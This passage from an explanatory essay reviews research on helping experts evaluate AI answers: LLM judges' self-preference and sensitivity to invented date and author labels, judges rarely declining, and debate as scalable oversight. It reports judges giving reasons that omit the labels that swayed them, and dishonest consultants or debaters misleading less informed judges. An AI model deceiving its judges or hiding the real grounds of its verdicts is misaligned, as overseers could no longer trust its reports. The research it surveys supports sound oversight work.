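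The study is small, though. GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, so the researchers probably compared one verdict per question. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the count by only one question in each field, and the gap between experts and lay raters was four or five questions. Szymanski and colleagues report that this gap was highly significant, but with one verdict per question it could be due to chance in either field.

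The written explanations are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked dangers like this. It also tended to judge more detailed answers to be clearer, whereas the experts preferred short answers in simple language.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Five models filled in a missing word or short term in sentences from German medical flashcards. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges then marked the answers as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged a kappa of 0.709. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten,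 and the weakest reached 0.327.

This task was much easier than judging a pair of long answers about diet, because its answers were a word or two long and the judges saw a correct one for comparison. The best judge was also about three years newer than GPT-4, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered most.

PRBench suggests that having a standard from an expert matters a lot. Its answers were long, but experts had written specific criteria for them. When two experts applied these criteria to answers for 101 tasks, they agreed with a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1's agreement with the same experts averaged 0.605. An LLM judge may therefore come close to an expert at applying a standard but still be worse at deciding what the standard should be.

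In the German study, four of the five judges that marked their own answers accepted them 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did, a bias that the best judge's kappa doesn't show. A bias of that size could reverse the ranking of two similar models. Developers can avoid it by choosing a judge unrelated to the models they are comparing.

The other problem is that judges rarely declined to mark an answer. Physicians could say that they lacked the expertise, and their typical rate of doing so rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. The two best judges never did. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on 12% of answers and expressed no doubt about any of them, so a developer couldn't have relied on it to flag answers for a physician to check. A low rate of declining isn't necessarily a fault, though, because a judge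 might not share a physician's gaps in knowledge.

### When a label changes the verdict

LLM judges also rely on surface cues. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers with invented labels. In one test, they labeled one answer as coming from 1950 and the other as coming from 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers.

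On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date. On 100 pairs of creative texts, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. The model judges also tended to prefer answers labelled as written by a person to those labelled as written by a language model, and on factual questions they most preferred answers labelled as written by an expert.

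The judges gave a short reason for each choice but seldom mentioned the labels. When judging factual answers, four of the six never mentioned the dates, and the other two mentioned them about half the time but were still swayed by them. Similarly, the raters in Wu's experiment gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Reading a judge's reasons is therefore a poor way to find its biases, and swapping the labels is a better test.

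Some of this behaviour is defensible. A 1950 answer to a scientific question may well be out of date, and the judge had no way to detect that the label was false. A preference for newer fiction is harder to defend. All six judges are old models by now. Developers can remove names and dates before judging, but they can't so easily remove cues in the text itself, such as a claim to be a doctor.

### Debate before a less informed judge

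In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The judge hears the best case for each answer and the objections to it. A lay judge who could never find the gap in the proof about four numbers might follow the objection if an opponent presented the numbers 100, 1, 1 and 1, since anyone can check that their product is more than 16.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* measured how often a single consultant could deceive a judge about a story the judge had not read. It also tested debates, in which two people who knew the story argued for opposite answers. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates, compared with 74% with one consultant, who might be arguing for the right or the wrong answer. Nearly half of the judges' errors in debates came from mistakes by the honest debater.

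In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two possible answers. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because it helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

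In both studies, the debaters' advantage over the judges was access to the story, which they could easily share by quoting it. The judges could see which quotations were genuine, and a judge who read the right passage had the knowledge needed to decide. But in medicine or mathematics, a layperson may not understand the decisive passage.

Later results fit this explanation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but the results were mixed when they didn't. Debate still worked better than a single consultant assigned to argue either side. Carro and colleagues, whose participants learned nothing from one model arguing for an assigned statement, found in 2026 that debate helped people correct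 their judgments but didn't help weaker AI models.

Debate brings two new risks. A dishonest debater can raise a technical objection to a correct answer, and if the judge can't follow the reply, the more fluent side may win. The debaters may also share a mistake. If both wrongly treated garlic as acidic enough to store safely in oil, neither would point out the error.

### What each aid still asks of an expert

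| Aid | Expert's work before rating | Expert's work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Write the criteria, or a reference answer, for each question | Read some answers without the rubric to find missing criteria |
| Model-written critique | None for each question | Settle objections that the rater can't check, and look for missed flaws |
| Automatic claim checking | None for each question | Look for omissions, bad inferences and misread sources |
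| LLM judge | Supply criteria or a reference answer on specialised subjects | Mark a sample of the judge's verdicts |
| Debate | Make sure that one of the competing answers is right | Settle technical disputes that the judge can't follow |

A formal proof checker requires less of raters than any of these, but it works only for claims that someone can state in a formal language.

Rubrics are worth the expert's time when many responses answer the same question. For new questions from users, critiques and claim checking are more practical, but the expert can't start until the answers exist, and by then there may be thousands. Szymanski and colleagues suggest using LLM judges to eliminate the worst models first. Experts would then compare only the best models, whose answers are the hardest to tell apart.

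Experts also have to check whether an aid works, and they need to read more answers to do this as models improve. If an expert carefully reads 100 randomly chosen answers that have passed every check and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. To be similarly sure that the rate is below 0.1%, the expert would have to read about 3,000 answers and find no errors.
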